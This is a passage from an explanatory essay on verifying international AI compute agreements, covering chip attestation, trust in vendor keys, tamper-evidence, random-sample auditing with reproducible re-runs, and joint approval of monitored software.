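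In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 more mechanisms, this time for governing models in use. Existing legal thresholds count only the computation used in training, although a model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer or making repeated attempts. Fifteen of the 20 build on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate if a highly capable state is running the model. These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two.

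### Whose chip to trust

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training and to check each other's attestations. The chips' secret keys come from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, all American companies. Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify such a key could in principle sign a valid attestation for any program, even without the chip. Chinese inspectors would have to trust that the US government had never asked one of these companies to do so. American inspectors would worry that the owners of chips in China could attack the hardware in private. These concerns would be reversed if China supplied the chips.

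Remote off-switches would make the problem worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states concerned, and it can't shut down a reactor remotely. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) calls for a similar international body to oversee attestation in AI hardware. Its members could share control of the inspections, but they would still need chips they trusted.

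Ansari argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. Even a rich state could hardly open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. This argument is strong for physical attacks but weak for backdoors added during design or manufacture, which could affect every chip in a production run. Ansari considers such backdoors the more serious threat from states. Publishing chip designs would help, though an inspector would still have to confirm that the factory had followed them.

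### Checking a random sample

A different approach avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. The operator commits to its records as it goes, and inspectors later check some of them:

1. The operator keeps a record of each job, including the model, the input and the output. It sends the inspectors only a fingerprint of the record.
2. The inspectors later choose some of the fingerprints at random.
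3. The operator brings the matching records to a facility that both sides control. If it has changed a record, the fingerprint no longer matches.
4. Computers in the facility run the job again and compare the result with the record.
5. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

Ansari describes a version for training that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The chips would regularly save copies of the weights and record their fingerprints, and the two sides would run the checks on a neutral cluster that both trusted. Shavit preferred this to zero-knowledge proofs, which would have taken too much computation. This version still relies on software in the chip to save accurate copies. Gloria Z describes a version that depends less on the chip, in which encrypted traffic passes through a gateway and an auditor picks pieces of it for the operator to account for.

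Each side could bring its own computer to the facility for the checks, run the same job and compare answers, so the two sides don't have to agree on which computer to use.

If one record in 1,000 is false, the chance that 3,000 random checks miss every false one is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is true whether the site ran ten million jobs or ten billion, so a bigger data centre doesn't need more checks. But random checks are a poor way to find a rare event. If one conversation in ten million helped somebody build a weapon, 3,000 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding one.

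The second run has to match the first exactly, or honest operators will appear to have cheated. Computers round numbers at each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. A machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. The operator therefore has to record details that affect the order, such as how many requests the chip processed together.

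The scheme, like an incident investigation, needs records that someone has kept and can open. Inspectors can't sample a job that nobody recorded, so they still need a complete list of chips and a way to detect undeclared work, such as power meters.

Both approaches also depend on who chooses the software. If a developer alone approves the program in a TEE, the attestation can be accurate even though the program doesn't log the jobs a regulator most wants to see. In the sampling scheme, an operator with sole control over what a record contains could leave out whatever would reveal a violation. Sealed hardware helps an overseer only if the overseer helps approve the code, including every later update. The service that holds the model's decryption key could enforce this by releasing the key only to programs that both the developer and the overseer have signed.
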